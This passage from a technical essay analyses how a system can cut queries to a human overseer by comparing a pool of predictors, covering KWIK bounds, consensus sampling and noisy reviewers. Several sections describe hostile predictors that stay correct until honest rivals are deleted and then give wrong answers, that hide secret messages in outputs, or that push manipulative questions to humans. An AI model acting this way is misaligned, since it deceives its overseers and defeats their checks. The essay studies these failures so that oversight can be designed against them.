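The coefficient gives a limit on the number of queries. After m random questions, every survivor has matched the truth on all of them, so probably none is wrong on much more than a share (ln N)/m of all questions. The chance that the next question is disputed is then at most about the coefficient times (ln N)/m. Adding these chances over T questions gives a limit of roughly the coefficient times ln N times ln T. For 1,024 thresholds and a million questions, this is about 190 queries, well above the 29 from the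 direct argument, but the method works for any pool. For the singletons, it gives a number far above the ordinary limit of 1,023, so the ordinary limit is more useful.

*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) applies this to a person's preferences between payments at different times, where the unknown is how strongly they discount the future. For a suitable distribution of questions, the coefficient is 2, and CAL needs exponentially fewer answers from the person than ordinary PAC learning. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) compares adversarial and random questions for predictors with numerical outputs. Its limit for adversarial questions grows with the "eluder dimension", roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which no answer is determined by the earlier ones. For random questions, the limit instead grows with a version of the disagreement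 coefficient, which is always smaller than the eluder dimension.

A low coefficient is also nearly necessary. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) considers systems that match the best predictor whenever they answer. If the share of questions such a system declines shrinks like 1/m as the number of examples, m, grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, then the coefficient must be low.

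With an infinite pool, random order may not help at all. In a case Balsubramani describes, the predictors are straight lines separating yes from no, and the questions are random points on two curved arcs, one for each answer. Whenever a new point arrives, some line that fits all the earlier answers cuts it off from its neighbors. A zero-error system therefore has to query the overseer on practically every question forever.

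Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, avoid this problem by making assumptions about both the answers and the questions. They represent each question as a point in d-dimensional space, typically the list of numbers that a language model produces for a text. Questions with the same answer must form a convex region, so any point on a straight line between two of them has that answer too. The questions must come independently from a distribution whose density stays between two positive constants throughout the space, which rules out the two arcs. As with the refund reviewer, the system sees the expert's answer only when it asks.

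Their zero-error system gives an answer only if the new question lies within the region spanned by earlier questions with that answer, and otherwise calls the expert. The expected number of calls over T questions grows at most like (log T)^d. In one dimension, the density condition is unnecessary and the bound is 2L ln(T + 1), where L is the number of possible answers. With two answers and a million questions, the bound is about 55 calls. This is higher than for the thresholds because the system starts without the information that yes lies on one side and no on the other.

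Réveillard and colleagues also prove that, in one dimension, no system can achieve a slower growth rate, even if it is allowed to guess, as long as a wrong guess is penalized at least as much as a call. The match is only in the growth rate, and for two answers and a million questions, their lower limit is less than one call.

They also show that their result requires random order. Their pool is infinite, so an adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the interval where the boundary between two answers might lie. The system then has a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly, and its cost grows in proportion to the number of questions. With a finite pool of N thresholds, this particular adversary would run out of disputed questions after about log₂ N.

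The number of dimensions, d, is a more practical obstacle. The spanned regions cover a substantial part of the space only once the number of labeled questions is exponential in d, and d ranges from 784 to 4,096 for the language models in Réveillard and colleagues' experiments. They therefore tested a version that also guesses when a question is much closer to one region than to any other. On Quora questions with 1,103 possible answers, with an error weighted 5.5 times as heavily as a call to the expert, the version that did best guessed often.

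## Disputed questions, the overseer's own errors, and hostile predictors

The Quora questions had a fixed list of possible answers, so a program could check whether two predictors agreed by comparing labels. Probabilities and free text need a different test. If two predictors put the chance that the reviewer says yes at 71% and 72%, their answers differ, but a system that queried the overseer over every such difference would hardly ever answer by itself.

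### Tolerances for probabilities

In Arbital's example, 100 experts each give a probability for a human's answer. If the predictions of the experts that have done well so far are all within a tolerance ε of each other, the system outputs one of those predictions. Otherwise it asks the human and rewards or penalizes the experts according to their predictions.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the survivors' predictions run from 0.62 to 0.70. If the correct predictor is among the survivors, the correct prediction is in that range, so every survivor's prediction is within 0.1 of it, and the midpoint, 0.66, is within 0.04. The system therefore still makes no errors, if "error" now means a prediction off by more than ε. But deleting a predictor after a single answer no longer works, because a "yes" from the reviewer doesn't contradict a prediction of 0.62 or even 0.05.

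A fixed tolerance also works badly for rare events. Predictions of 0.1% and 5% agree within a tolerance of 0.1, but if the event is a disaster, the second prediction means fifty times the risk. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator, describes a rule without a fixed tolerance. By design, the program underestimates the probability of each action, and it queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

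One way to do this is to take each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Say one model gives a dangerous action 0.1% and the safe alternative 99.9%, while another gives them 5% and 95%. The program takes the dangerous action 0.1% of the time and the safe one 95% of the time, and asks the human in the remaining 4.9% of cases. If either model is correct, the program takes the dangerous action no more often than the human would have.

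### Agreement between texts

Two good models asked to write the same refund letter will almost never choose the same words. A program could compare the meanings instead, but it could make mistakes. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. It is concerned with harms that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or a well-hidden vulnerability in a long program.

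Their method needs to draw answers from each model and to calculate how likely each model was to produce any given answer. Language models allow both, because they generate text piece by piece with known probabilities. The user assumes that s of the k models are safe, without knowing which ones, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
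2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly this answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer fails this test, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

If three models, two of them safe, have chances of one, two and three in a million of writing an answer, the procedure accepts it with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. If instead one model writes an answer 90% of the time because the answer contains a hidden message, and the other two would each write it one time in a million, the procedure accepts it with a probability of about 1 in 300,000.

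Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of outputs someone might consider unsafe, the chance of an output from that set is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. This is weaker than a guarantee of zero errors, and Kalai points out in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that it is useful only when a safe model is extremely unlikely to produce the harm. If people can jailbreak each model 5% of the time, an R of 10 gives a limit of 50%.

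The guarantee on abstention also assumes that more than half of the models are safe and that the safe ones overlap, meaning they give substantial probability to the same answers. To measure the overlap, Kalai and colleagues take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each possible answer, and add these up. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no possible answer in common have an overlap of 0. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of at least 0.2, the procedure abstains with probability at most 0.9^R over R rounds. This bound is 35% for ten rounds and just under 1% for 44.

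More rounds normally allow more risk, but in this example the proofs of Kalai and colleagues also imply that the risk never exceeds ten times the safe average, however many rounds there are. The limit of R times the average matters when nobody knows the overlap.

They tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and because the third gave all its probability to its own image, which made that image easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe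 images could be as high as 12%.

The outputs of separately trained language models may overlap very little, especially on long texts, where small differences in style, such as punctuation, can add up. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer with short hints from larger ones, so that the outputs stay closer together. The problem is smaller for short, tightly specified answers, and for yes/no decisions overlap and agreement are the same thing.

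*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often and proposes a variant that never abstains. After R failed rounds, the variant takes the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest sum of its n − s highest probabilities, where n is the number of models and s is the number assumed safe. With three models and two assumed safe, that sum is the highest probability that any single model gives the answer. This last step favors an answer that one model strongly prefers, which the original method was meant to guard against. The paper's risk bound treats the chance of reaching this step as negligible, but the system reaches it almost every time if the overlap between the models is tiny.

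A system with an overseer can query the overseer instead of abstaining. But consensus sampling never deletes a model, so it has no counterpart to the N − 1 limit. An abstention rate of 1% on 100,000 questions a day means 1,000 queries a day, indefinitely. If only one model is safe, the limit on risk still holds, but the others can make the system abstain on every question.

### When the overseer is wrong

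Even when disagreement is easy to recognize, the proof of zero errors holds only if the overseer's answers are correct. If the overseer misreads a date on a disputed request, the system deletes every predictor that gave the right answer, including the always-correct one. The remaining predictors may later agree on wrong answers, which the system will give without querying the overseer.

Even a low error rate is dangerous over many queries. A pool of 100 predictors can require 99 queries. If the overseer has an independent 1% chance of error on each query, the always-correct predictor has a 37% chance of remaining in the pool after all 99. With a 10% error rate, that chance is about 0.003%.

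The obvious remedy is to ask several times about each disputed question and use the majority answer. Suppose each reply is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent observations ends up far from its expected value. For m replies, it gives

P(at least half are wrong) ≤ exp(−2m(0.5 − 0.1)²) = exp(−0.32m).

The chance that any of the 99 majority answers is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, a rule called the union bound. The total risk of failure is therefore at most 5% if 99 × exp(−0.32m) ≤ 0.05, which holds when m is at least 23.7. So 25 replies per disputed question are enough, or at most 2,475 in all.

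Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but overestimates how many replies are needed. An exact binomial calculation shows that 11 are enough. The system can also stop as soon as six replies match, which takes fewer than seven replies on average, or about 660 for the whole pool.

The number of replies needed per question grows slowly with the size of the pool. By the same Hoeffding calculation, a pool of a million predictors needs 53 replies per question, about twice as many as a pool of 100. The number depends more on the reviewer's accuracy. If 40% of the replies are wrong, a pool of 100 needs 381 per question, and if half are wrong, no number of replies is enough.

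All of this depends on the errors being independent. Asking the same reviewer 25 times in a row would mostly test their memory, so the company would need to ask different reviewers or leave long gaps between requests. Even then, repetition doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If an error rate of 10% means that all the reviewers misjudge the same tenth of the requests, rather than each slipping on a different tenth, 25 replies are no better than one.

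Whether such a shared misjudgment counts as a mistake depends on what the predictors are supposed to predict. If the goal is to predict what the reviewers would say, their shared opinion is correct by definition. If the goal is to follow the company's written policy or the law, that opinion may be wrong, and the system will then delete a predictor that applies the rules correctly.

### When the true answer is a probability

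Careful reviewers sometimes disagree. Suppose the question is what share of them would approve a particular kind of request, and each reply is a yes or no from one randomly chosen reviewer. The system then has to estimate a proportion, which takes more replies than finding out which answer is more common.

Li and colleagues treat this as learning the bias of a coin. If the system could observe the probability directly, one query would be enough. When each query shows only heads or tails, they prove that

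(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

queries are enough to estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 queries. Reducing the permitted failure risk to 2.5% raises the number only to 220, but halving the tolerance to 0.05 raises it to 738.

The system can't always repeat a question. In the KWIK protocol, it gets one observation each time it outputs "I don't know", and the same question may never recur. Li and colleagues therefore also give a method that combines evidence from different disputed questions. When two predictions differ by more than ε, the system queries the overseer and adds the squared error of each prediction to that predictor's total. After enough queries, it deletes the predictor with the larger total.

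Predictors whose predictions are closer together can require more queries. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, two predictors that always differ by slightly more than 0.1 may require about 3,276 queries, but 52 are enough if one always predicts 10% and the other 90%. Li and colleagues leave open whether there is a general way to convert a KWIK method for noiseless answers into one that works with noise. For linear formulas with d unknown coefficients, noise raises their limit from d queries to roughly d³/ε⁴.

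### Predictors that disagree on purpose

The predictors considered so far make mistakes by accident. A hostile predictor gives wrong answers where they do the most damage, either because someone built it that way or because it is a program with goals of its own. It may answer correctly for years and then give a single wrong answer when a great deal depends on it.

In 2015, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how a system could find such disagreements before they caused harm. The example with 100,000 predictions a day and time for one human answer illustrates this problem. His statement of the problem on Arbital requires a solution to work even when the errors are adversarial. One case he considered is a predictor that gives 50% probability to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation. Whoever controls the simulation could make that hypothesis's predictions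 differ from those of the ordinary hypothesis in only a few carefully chosen situations. A human answer in any one of them would rule out the simulation hypothesis, but randomly chosen questions would probably miss them all.

Christiano notes that if the predictor consists of an explicit list of hypotheses, and at least one in a thousand is good enough, a standard method leads to at most 1,000 bad days. In this method, the system asks the human each day about the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Christiano doubts that any method can do much better in the worst case, in which many equally likely hypotheses each make one unusual prediction. His open problem concerns predictors without an explicit list, such as a single large network. With these predictors, the system can't easily tell whether it answered a question badly or the question was just hard to predict.

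Searching for disagreement creates another danger. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor points out that a hostile predictor could deliberately disagree with the good one on a "weird" question, and that asking a human that question could have bad results. For example, the question might be a message designed to manipulate whoever reads it, and a system that searches all possible questions for disagreement would find it and show it to the human.

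This is why her scheme queries the overseer only about questions that come up anyway. A hostile predictor can then wait for a particular question but can't write one. Taylor argues that waiting gives it little power, because a question that arises naturally is unlikely to be bad to ask a human if the rest of the system is set up properly. That condition matters for the refund company, because its customers write their own requests and the rule doesn't stop them from trying to manipulate the reviewer.

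Christiano replied that the systems he was considering depend on their answers to far more questions than anyone actually asks. His Arbital statement gives the example of estimating how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. A person might split this into the primes that begin with 10 and those that begin with 11, and keep splitting each group. This creates a tree of an enormous number of possible questions, and one bad prediction deep in it can spoil the estimate at the top.

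Taylor answered that a question too dangerous to ask a human is probably also too dangerous to use inside the tree. If the questions are safe, the system can trace a disagreement from the top. Suppose two predictors give different totals for the primes that begin with 10 but agree that a person would add the counts for 100 and 101. They must then disagree on at least one of those counts, and the system can move down to it. In this example, it reaches the source of the disagreement in at most about 100 steps, although the tree has more than 2¹⁰⁰ questions. Christiano withdrew his objection but said he would still like to construct problematic questions in advance, which Taylor's method doesn't quite allow. He added that these questions would have to look much like the ones that actually arise.

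### How many queries a hostile predictor can force

As long as an always-correct predictor remains and the overseer's answers are correct, a hostile predictor can't cause an error, because the system answers by itself only when the always-correct predictor agrees. The most a hostile predictor can do is force one query by giving a wrong answer, because the overseer then gives the right answer and the system deletes the hostile predictor.

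Hostile predictors can't exceed this limit by colluding. If ten of them give a wrong answer to the same question, they force only one query, and the system deletes all ten. They can force ten queries only by giving wrong answers one at a time. The limit also holds if they change their answers in response to earlier events, because the argument depends only on their answers when a query takes place.

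Hostile predictors also cannot influence the stream of questions through the system's answers. Every answer is correct whether or not it came from the overseer, so the customers receive the same decisions with or without hostile predictors in the pool. Hostile predictors can change only when and how often the system queries the overseer. None of this holds if a hostile predictor remains in the pool after the always-correct one is removed, which can happen after a single wrong answer from the overseer.

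The limit is also less useful when the answers are noisy. With 25 replies per disputed question, one hostile predictor can use up 25 of the reviewers' answers. If the predictors give probabilities, a hostile one can stay just over ε away from the correct prediction. In the earlier example with two predictors, the system might then need thousands of queries to delete it.

The number of hostile predictors may be a bigger problem. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter describes N hypotheses about a human and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a different bad hypothesis predicts something other than the right action. The system can't tell these cases apart beforehand, so it has to ask the overseer every time. The commenter thinks the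 correct model of a human would probably start with a probability below 2^(−10¹⁴). A list of equally likely models that included it would then have more than 2^(10¹⁴) entries, which would make the N − 1 limit too high to be useful.

Another commenter sketches a way to make fewer queries if the system knows an upper limit on the hostile predictors' total weight. When predictors disagree on a yes/no question, the system follows the heavier side if it leads by more than this limit, since the hostile predictors can't have changed the outcome. Otherwise it asks the human. Each query removes about half of the remaining weight at first, but may remove only one predictor once the remaining weight is close to the limit.

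In a pool of 1,024 predictors with equal weights and at most eight hostile ones, this rule needs at most 17 queries instead of 1,023, but it no longer guarantees zero errors. It assumes that any decision the other predictors would reach without the hostile ones is safe, so it accepts their mistakes. In the pool with one predictor for each account, the system would wrongly answer no for the one correct account every time it came up, because more than a thousand predictors predict no and only one predicts yes.

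For very large pools, the number of queries depends mainly on the ratio of the hostile predictors' total weight to the correct predictor's weight. The commenter who described the N decisions thinks there is a significant chance that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the reduction in queries would not be enough.

### Queries at a bad moment

A hostile predictor that can force only one query can still force it at a bad time. Taylor herself notes that the predictors might disagree when the system can't safely wait for a human. A refund can usually wait a few days, but a system that controls a vehicle may have less than a second. Waiting can then do as much harm as a wrong answer, and the guarantee of zero errors doesn't cover that harm.

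Taylor's partial solution is for the system to try to predict which questions will come up, find one on which the predictors disagree, and ask about it early. KWIK-style methods generally still work with these extra questions. But the search has to be weak, or hostile predictors could again put a question of their own design in front of the human. Taylor would therefore not let the search examine the predictors' internal workings or go through a huge number of possibilities.

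The same restriction limits what the search can find. Suppose a million different emergencies are possible and a hostile predictor is wrong about only one of them. A search that tries 1,000 at random has a 0.1% chance of including that one. It would be much more likely to find an error if the predictor were wrong about emergencies in general.

Bad timing could also affect many systems at once. In reply to the weighted rule, the commenter who described the N decisions asks whether it is safe for a system to wait for a human at all, or whether all the aligned systems might stop at the same moment. If a thousand companies used the same pool, one hostile predictor could force a query at all of them on the same day. Each system would stay within its own limit of N − 1 queries, but there might not be enough people to answer all the queries.

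## What fails when no predictor is always right

Without an always-correct predictor, the system still makes at most N − 1 queries, but it can be wrong on almost every question.

### One query and 999 errors

Suppose the pool has two predictors, A and B, and the run has 1,000 yes/no questions. A is wrong only on the first question, and B is right only on that question.

A and B disagree on the first question, so the system queries the overseer and deletes A. With only B left, no further disagreement is possible, and the system gives B's answer to the remaining 999 questions, all of which it gets wrong. It has made only one query, the N − 1 limit for a pool of two. If the company had used A alone, it would have made one error and no queries.

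The procedure keeps the predictor that goes longest without an error on a disputed question. Once the others are gone, that predictor's later errors don't change the result. If one predictor is always correct, the procedure never deletes it. Otherwise, the procedure can delete a predictor for a single error and keep a much worse one.

A hostile predictor could follow B's course deliberately. If all its competitors are fallible, it can answer correctly until each of them has made a mistake, then start giving wrong answers once it is the only predictor left.

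The system can quickly delete every honest predictor. Suppose nine honest predictors are each independently wrong on a random 1% of questions, and a tenth, hostile predictor answers every question correctly for now. Whenever an honest predictor errs, the hostile one disagrees with it, so the system queries the overseer and deletes the honest predictor. Deleting all nine takes about 280 questions on average and at most nine queries. The hostile predictor doesn't need to know which predictors are left, because if it waits 1,000 questions before giving a wrong answer, the chance that any honest predictor remains is about 0.04%.

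The same thing can happen by accident. Say A is wrong on 1% of questions and B on 10%, again independently. They first disagree after about nine questions on average. In one run out of twelve, A is wrong in that first disagreement and the system deletes the better predictor. Either way, it never queries the overseer again. Over 100,000 questions, it makes about 1,000 errors if it keeps A and about 10,000 if it keeps B.

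### Why no alarm sounds

No analysis of the system's own records could reveal that anything has gone wrong. In the run with 999 errors, the records contain one disagreement, one answer from the overseer and then 999 questions with a unanimous answer. The records would be identical if B were always correct.

With yes/no questions, the pool never becomes empty, so after any number of queries at least one predictor has matched every answer the overseer has given. Only a question on which the remaining predictors agree could show that the pool has no always-correct predictor, and the procedure never asks the overseer those questions.

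When the refund reviewer relaxes the 30-day rule in December, for example, all four predictors still predict refusal for late returns of opened items, so the system refuses these returns all month without querying the reviewer.

In the two-predictor run, full feedback would reveal on the second question that B was wrong, after one error instead of 999. Both predictors would then have given a wrong answer, and the procedure has no rule for that case.

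With three or more possible answers, the pool can become empty even under query-only feedback. Suppose the reviewer can approve a refund, refuse it or offer an exchange, and two predictors remain. One predicts "approve", the other predicts "refuse", and the reviewer offers an exchange, so the system deletes both. On the next question, Li and colleagues' check for an empty list of answers shows that the true rule was never in the pool. The customer still got the right answer, because the reviewer gave it, but some earlier unanimous answers may have been wrong.

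This alarm is unreliable because it sounds only if all the surviving predictors are wrong about the same question and disagree with each other. If they share a wrong answer, the system doesn't query the overseer, and once only one predictor is left, the alarm can never sound.

For example, suppose two remaining predictors are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently, and each question has two equally likely wrong answers. Exactly one predictor is wrong on 18% of questions, and both are wrong in different ways on 0.5%. Their first disagreement therefore eliminates both only about 3% of the time. The other 97% of the time, it leaves one fallible predictor, which then answers every remaining question.

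### When someone is right each time

A pool of predictors has *coverage* if, on each question, at least one member is right. An always-correct predictor guarantees coverage, but a pool can have coverage without one. The run with 999 errors had coverage, although neither of its two predictors was always right. The errors came from deleting A, the only predictor with the right answers to the other 999 questions.

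A system that relies on coverage can avoid this by keeping all N original predictors. It queries the overseer whenever any two of them disagree, and otherwise gives their shared answer. It makes no errors, because if all N agree and at least one is right, they are all right. But A and B disagree on all 1,000 questions, so the system makes 1,000 queries.

For yes/no questions, the worst cases over a run of T questions with at least two predictors are as follows:

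| Condition on the pool | Deleting predictors that were wrong | Deleting nobody |
|---|---|---|
| An always-correct predictor | No errors, at most N − 1 queries | No errors, up to T queries |
| Coverage only | Up to T − 1 errors, at most N − 1 queries | No errors, up to T queries |
| Neither | Up to T errors, at most N − 1 queries | Up to T errors, up to T queries |

No procedure can guarantee zero errors and still reduce the number of queries for every pool with coverage. A pool might have one predictor that always answers yes and another that always answers no. One of them is right on any yes/no question, so the pool has coverage whatever the true answers are, and knowing this tells the system nothing about those answers. Any answer the system gives without querying the overseer could be wrong, so it has to query every question to guarantee zero errors.

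For yes/no questions, assuming coverage is also close to assuming what one wants to prove. Coverage fails only when all N predictors give the same wrong answer, which is exactly when a system that deletes no predictors makes an error. With more than two possible answers, assuming coverage is slightly stronger than assuming that this system makes no errors. If every predictor is wrong but they disagree, coverage fails, yet the system still queries the overseer and gives the right answer.

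The assumption is still useful because one can estimate how often it fails. Suppose five predictors are each wrong on 2% of yes/no questions, independently. They disagree on about 9.6% of questions, so a system with 100,000 questions a day makes about 9,600 queries a day. All five are wrong on about three questions in a billion, or about once every eight and a half years. With ten such predictors, unanimous errors would be even rarer, but the system would make about 18,300 queries a day. The estimate for unanimous errors is far too low if the predictors tend to be wrong about the same questions, as real AI models often are.

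### A single predictor that may be wrong once

When every predictor in the pool can be wrong, deleting a predictor after one error is too strict, but never deleting any requires too many overseer queries. One compromise is to assume that the best predictor makes at most a small number of errors, ℓ, over the whole run. This limit is called the *error allowance*, and an always-correct predictor corresponds to ℓ = 0.

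Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the original guarantee is impossible if the best predictor may make even a small number of errors. If it may make ℓ errors, an adversary can force any system that guarantees fewer than ℓ errors to query the overseer without limit. This is true even with only one predictor.

The simplest case is ℓ = 1 with a system that must make no errors. The only predictor always says yes, and the system knows that at most one of the predictor's answers in the whole run is wrong. When a new question arrives, the adversary can make yes wrong by choosing this question as the one exception, or make no wrong by letting the predictor be right, so the system has to query the overseer.

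The overseer says yes, and the predictor still hasn't made its one permitted error, so the system is in the same position when the next question arrives. It has to query on every question, however long the run is. The adversary never needs to use the permitted error. Using it on a query would help the system, which could then safely say yes to every later question.

A single predictor that makes at most one error can be turned into a pool that contains an always-correct predictor. Over 1,000 questions, the original predictor is either right throughout or wrong on exactly one, which gives 1,001 possibilities. A pool with one predictor for each possibility must contain one that is always correct. The N − 1 limit for this pool is 1,000 queries, enough to ask about every question. If two errors are permitted, the same construction produces a pool of 500,501 predictors.

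For larger allowances, suppose the system guarantees at most k errors, where k is less than ℓ. The adversary presents a new question each time and decides the true answer as follows:

1. If the system queries, the true answer is yes.
2. If the system says no by itself, the true answer is yes. The system makes an error and the predictor doesn't.
3. If the system says yes by itself, the true answer is no. Both make an error.

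The system is wrong every time it answers by itself. If it did this k + 1 times, it would break its guarantee of at most k errors. The predictor would have made at most k + 1 errors, which is within its limit of ℓ, so the adversary would have followed the rules. The system can therefore answer at most k questions by itself. If the predictor may make three errors and the system may make two, the adversary can force at least 9,998 queries in a run of 10,000 questions.

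A larger pool does not help, because the adversary can pick any one member and base the true answers on it in the same way. Full feedback, which Zhang and Chaudhuri assume, does not help either. With query-only feedback the system has less information, so it cannot do better.

The result also holds for systems that use randomness, in which case the limit applies to the expected number of errors. Suppose ℓ = 1 and the system may make at most 0.01 errors on average over the whole run. The adversary knows the system's probabilities but can't predict its individual random choices. If the system had more than a 1% chance of saying yes without querying on some question, the adversary could put the exception there and break the guarantee. So that chance is at most 1% on every question, and the system can hardly ever say no without querying, since no is usually wrong. Over 100,000 questions, it has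 to make about 99,000 queries on average, so accepting a 1% risk of error saves only about 1% of the queries.

How errors are counted toward ℓ matters in practice. Zhang and Chaudhuri first define ℓ as the number of different questions on which the predictor is wrong. They then show that the same analysis holds if ℓ counts every error during the run, because the system can make every question different by attaching the round number to it. Under the second definition, a single fault that makes a predictor wrongly refuse the same kind of refund 500 times in December counts as 500 errors.

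The requirement is stricter for infinite pools. Suppose the supply of accounts is unlimited and the pool contains every rule that outputs yes for all but at most d accounts. This pool has an ordinary Littlestone dimension of d, so an adversary can force d errors on a system that never queries. If the best rule may also be wrong on ℓ accounts, the correct answer can be no for up to ℓ + d accounts. The argument for a single predictor then applies with ℓ + d in place of ℓ, so a system that guarantees fewer than ℓ + d errors can't limit its queries. With d = 1, a zero-error system may have to query forever even if one of the rules is always correct.

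For a finite pool, Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the number of queries can again be limited if the system has full feedback and is allowed at least ℓ errors of its own. A company that can't find an always-correct predictor therefore has to accept some errors or keep querying the overseer indefinitely.

### When the overseer's rule could be almost anything

The system with a single predictor has nearly complete information about the true answers, while the agent in Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result has very little. Unless it queries its mentor constantly, that agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is always safe, the situations arrive in random order, and the agent is told in advance which situations it will face.

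In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The adversary divides this range into equal sections and, in effect, flips a coin to choose the safe action in each. Asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time.

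In this model, a wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe that is zero when the situation is at the edge of its section and highest when it is in the middle. The risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, so narrow sections limit how dangerous a wrong action can be. The adversary needs enough sections that the agent can't ask about them all, but few enough that the wrong actions still add up to a large risk.

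Suppose L = 1 and the agent faces a million situations but can ask about only 100. The adversary uses 10,000 sections, each receiving about 100 situations. At least 9,900 sections never get a query, so the agent takes the wrong action about 495,000 times. Each wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about 4 in a million. With 10,000 queries instead of 100, the adversary could use 20,000 sections, and that chance would still be about 4%.

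This doesn't contradict the guarantees for a finite pool. Each pattern of coin flips is a possible predictor, so 10,000 sections correspond to a pool of 2^10,000 predictors, one of which is always correct. With this pool, the enumeration algorithm would make no errors and would query once in each section, for at most 10,000 queries. The adversary wins by using more sections than the agent has queries. It can add sections as the run gets longer, so no single finite pool contains all the rules it might use.

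Plaut and colleagues avoid the impossibility result with two kinds of assumption. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and every finite pool has one. A finite VC dimension is also enough if each situation is drawn from a probability distribution that the adversary chooses but can't concentrate too heavily on a few cases. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of questions for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

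The second assumption, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor takes in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. The adversary's construction satisfies this assumption, so the assumption isn't enough by itself.

Their algorithm gives each policy a weight and usually picks a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights. It also queries the mentor at random moments and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer, rather than deleting a policy after one mistake as the enumeration algorithm would. This part of the algorithm keeps the number of wrong actions low.

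To limit the harm from each wrong action, the algorithm also checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar situation, and queries the mentor if not. The agent can still make mistakes, but only by taking actions that the mentor has taken in similar situations.

As the run gets longer, the share of situations that need a query and the added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, both shrink toward zero, but slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the limit on queries over T situations grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100,000 queries in a million situations for n = 1, and about 720,000 for n = 10. For n = 10, the limit on the added risk shrinks like T^(−1/21), which is still about 0.5 after a million situations.

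The first assumption still requires the mentor's policy to be in the class. In the terms used for pools, one policy must always be correct, although the class may be infinite. The weights make a single mistake less damaging to a policy, but the proof doesn't cover a mentor whose policy is missing from the class.

Plaut and colleagues have a separate algorithm that doesn't need a list of policies, for situations described by a single number. It assumes that the mentor's choice of action changes only a limited number of times as that number increases. The algorithm divides the number line into short intervals, queries the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer for other situations in the same interval. After using an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and queries again where necessary.

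For example, suppose the mentor approves everything below an unknown threshold and rejects everything above it. With L = 1, situations between 0 and 1, and a run of a million situations, one setting of this algorithm makes at most 100,000 queries and adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, even if an adversary picks every situation. A system that must never make an error couldn't have such a limit on its queries, because there are infinitely many possible thresholds. With this algorithm, the agent can be wrong near the threshold because errors there carry little risk.

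If every wrong action is a catastrophe, local generalization no longer holds, and Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem becomes impossible again even for a very simple class, in which the mentor says yes inside one interval and no everywhere else. Let the situations be random numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose the interval is one of 10,000 equal sections and the agent can make 100 queries in a million situations. The chance that even one query falls inside the interval is at most 1%, but about 100 of the situations will. The agent is wrong if it says no to those, and almost certainly wrong if it says yes in a section it hasn't asked about, because thousands of other sections could be the right one. The probability of at least one error is about 99%.

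This doesn't conflict with the zero-error system of Réveillard and colleagues, because that system requires all questions with the same answer to form a single connected region. Here, the questions answered no usually lie on both sides of the interval, so we can't infer anything about the points between a no on the far left and a no on the far right.

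## How often real pools of AI models are wrong together

A predictor that is wrong on one question in a thousand is very unlikely to get through a long run without an error. If its errors are independent from one question to the next, the chance that it makes none in 10,000 questions is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. A pool of 100 such predictors, all independent of each other, has only about a 0.45% chance of containing one that is always correct. The pool would need about 15,000 predictors for an even chance. Its limit of N − 1 queries would then exceed the 10,000 questions, so the company might as well send every question to the reviewer.

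The result is very sensitive to the error rate. If each of the 100 predictors is wrong on one question in 2,000 instead, the chance that at least one makes no errors over 10,000 questions rises to 49%. But a company with 100,000 questions a day reaches 10,000 in less than two and a half hours, and by the end of the day the chance is practically zero again.

When predictors fail on the same questions, their perfect runs also tend to coincide, so a pool of 100 gives the company fewer separate chances of finding an always-correct predictor than 100 independent ones would.

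### One cause that defeats every predictor

Coverage is easier to achieve because it requires only that at least one member is right on each question. If five predictors are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, and their errors are independent, all five are wrong on one question in 100,000.

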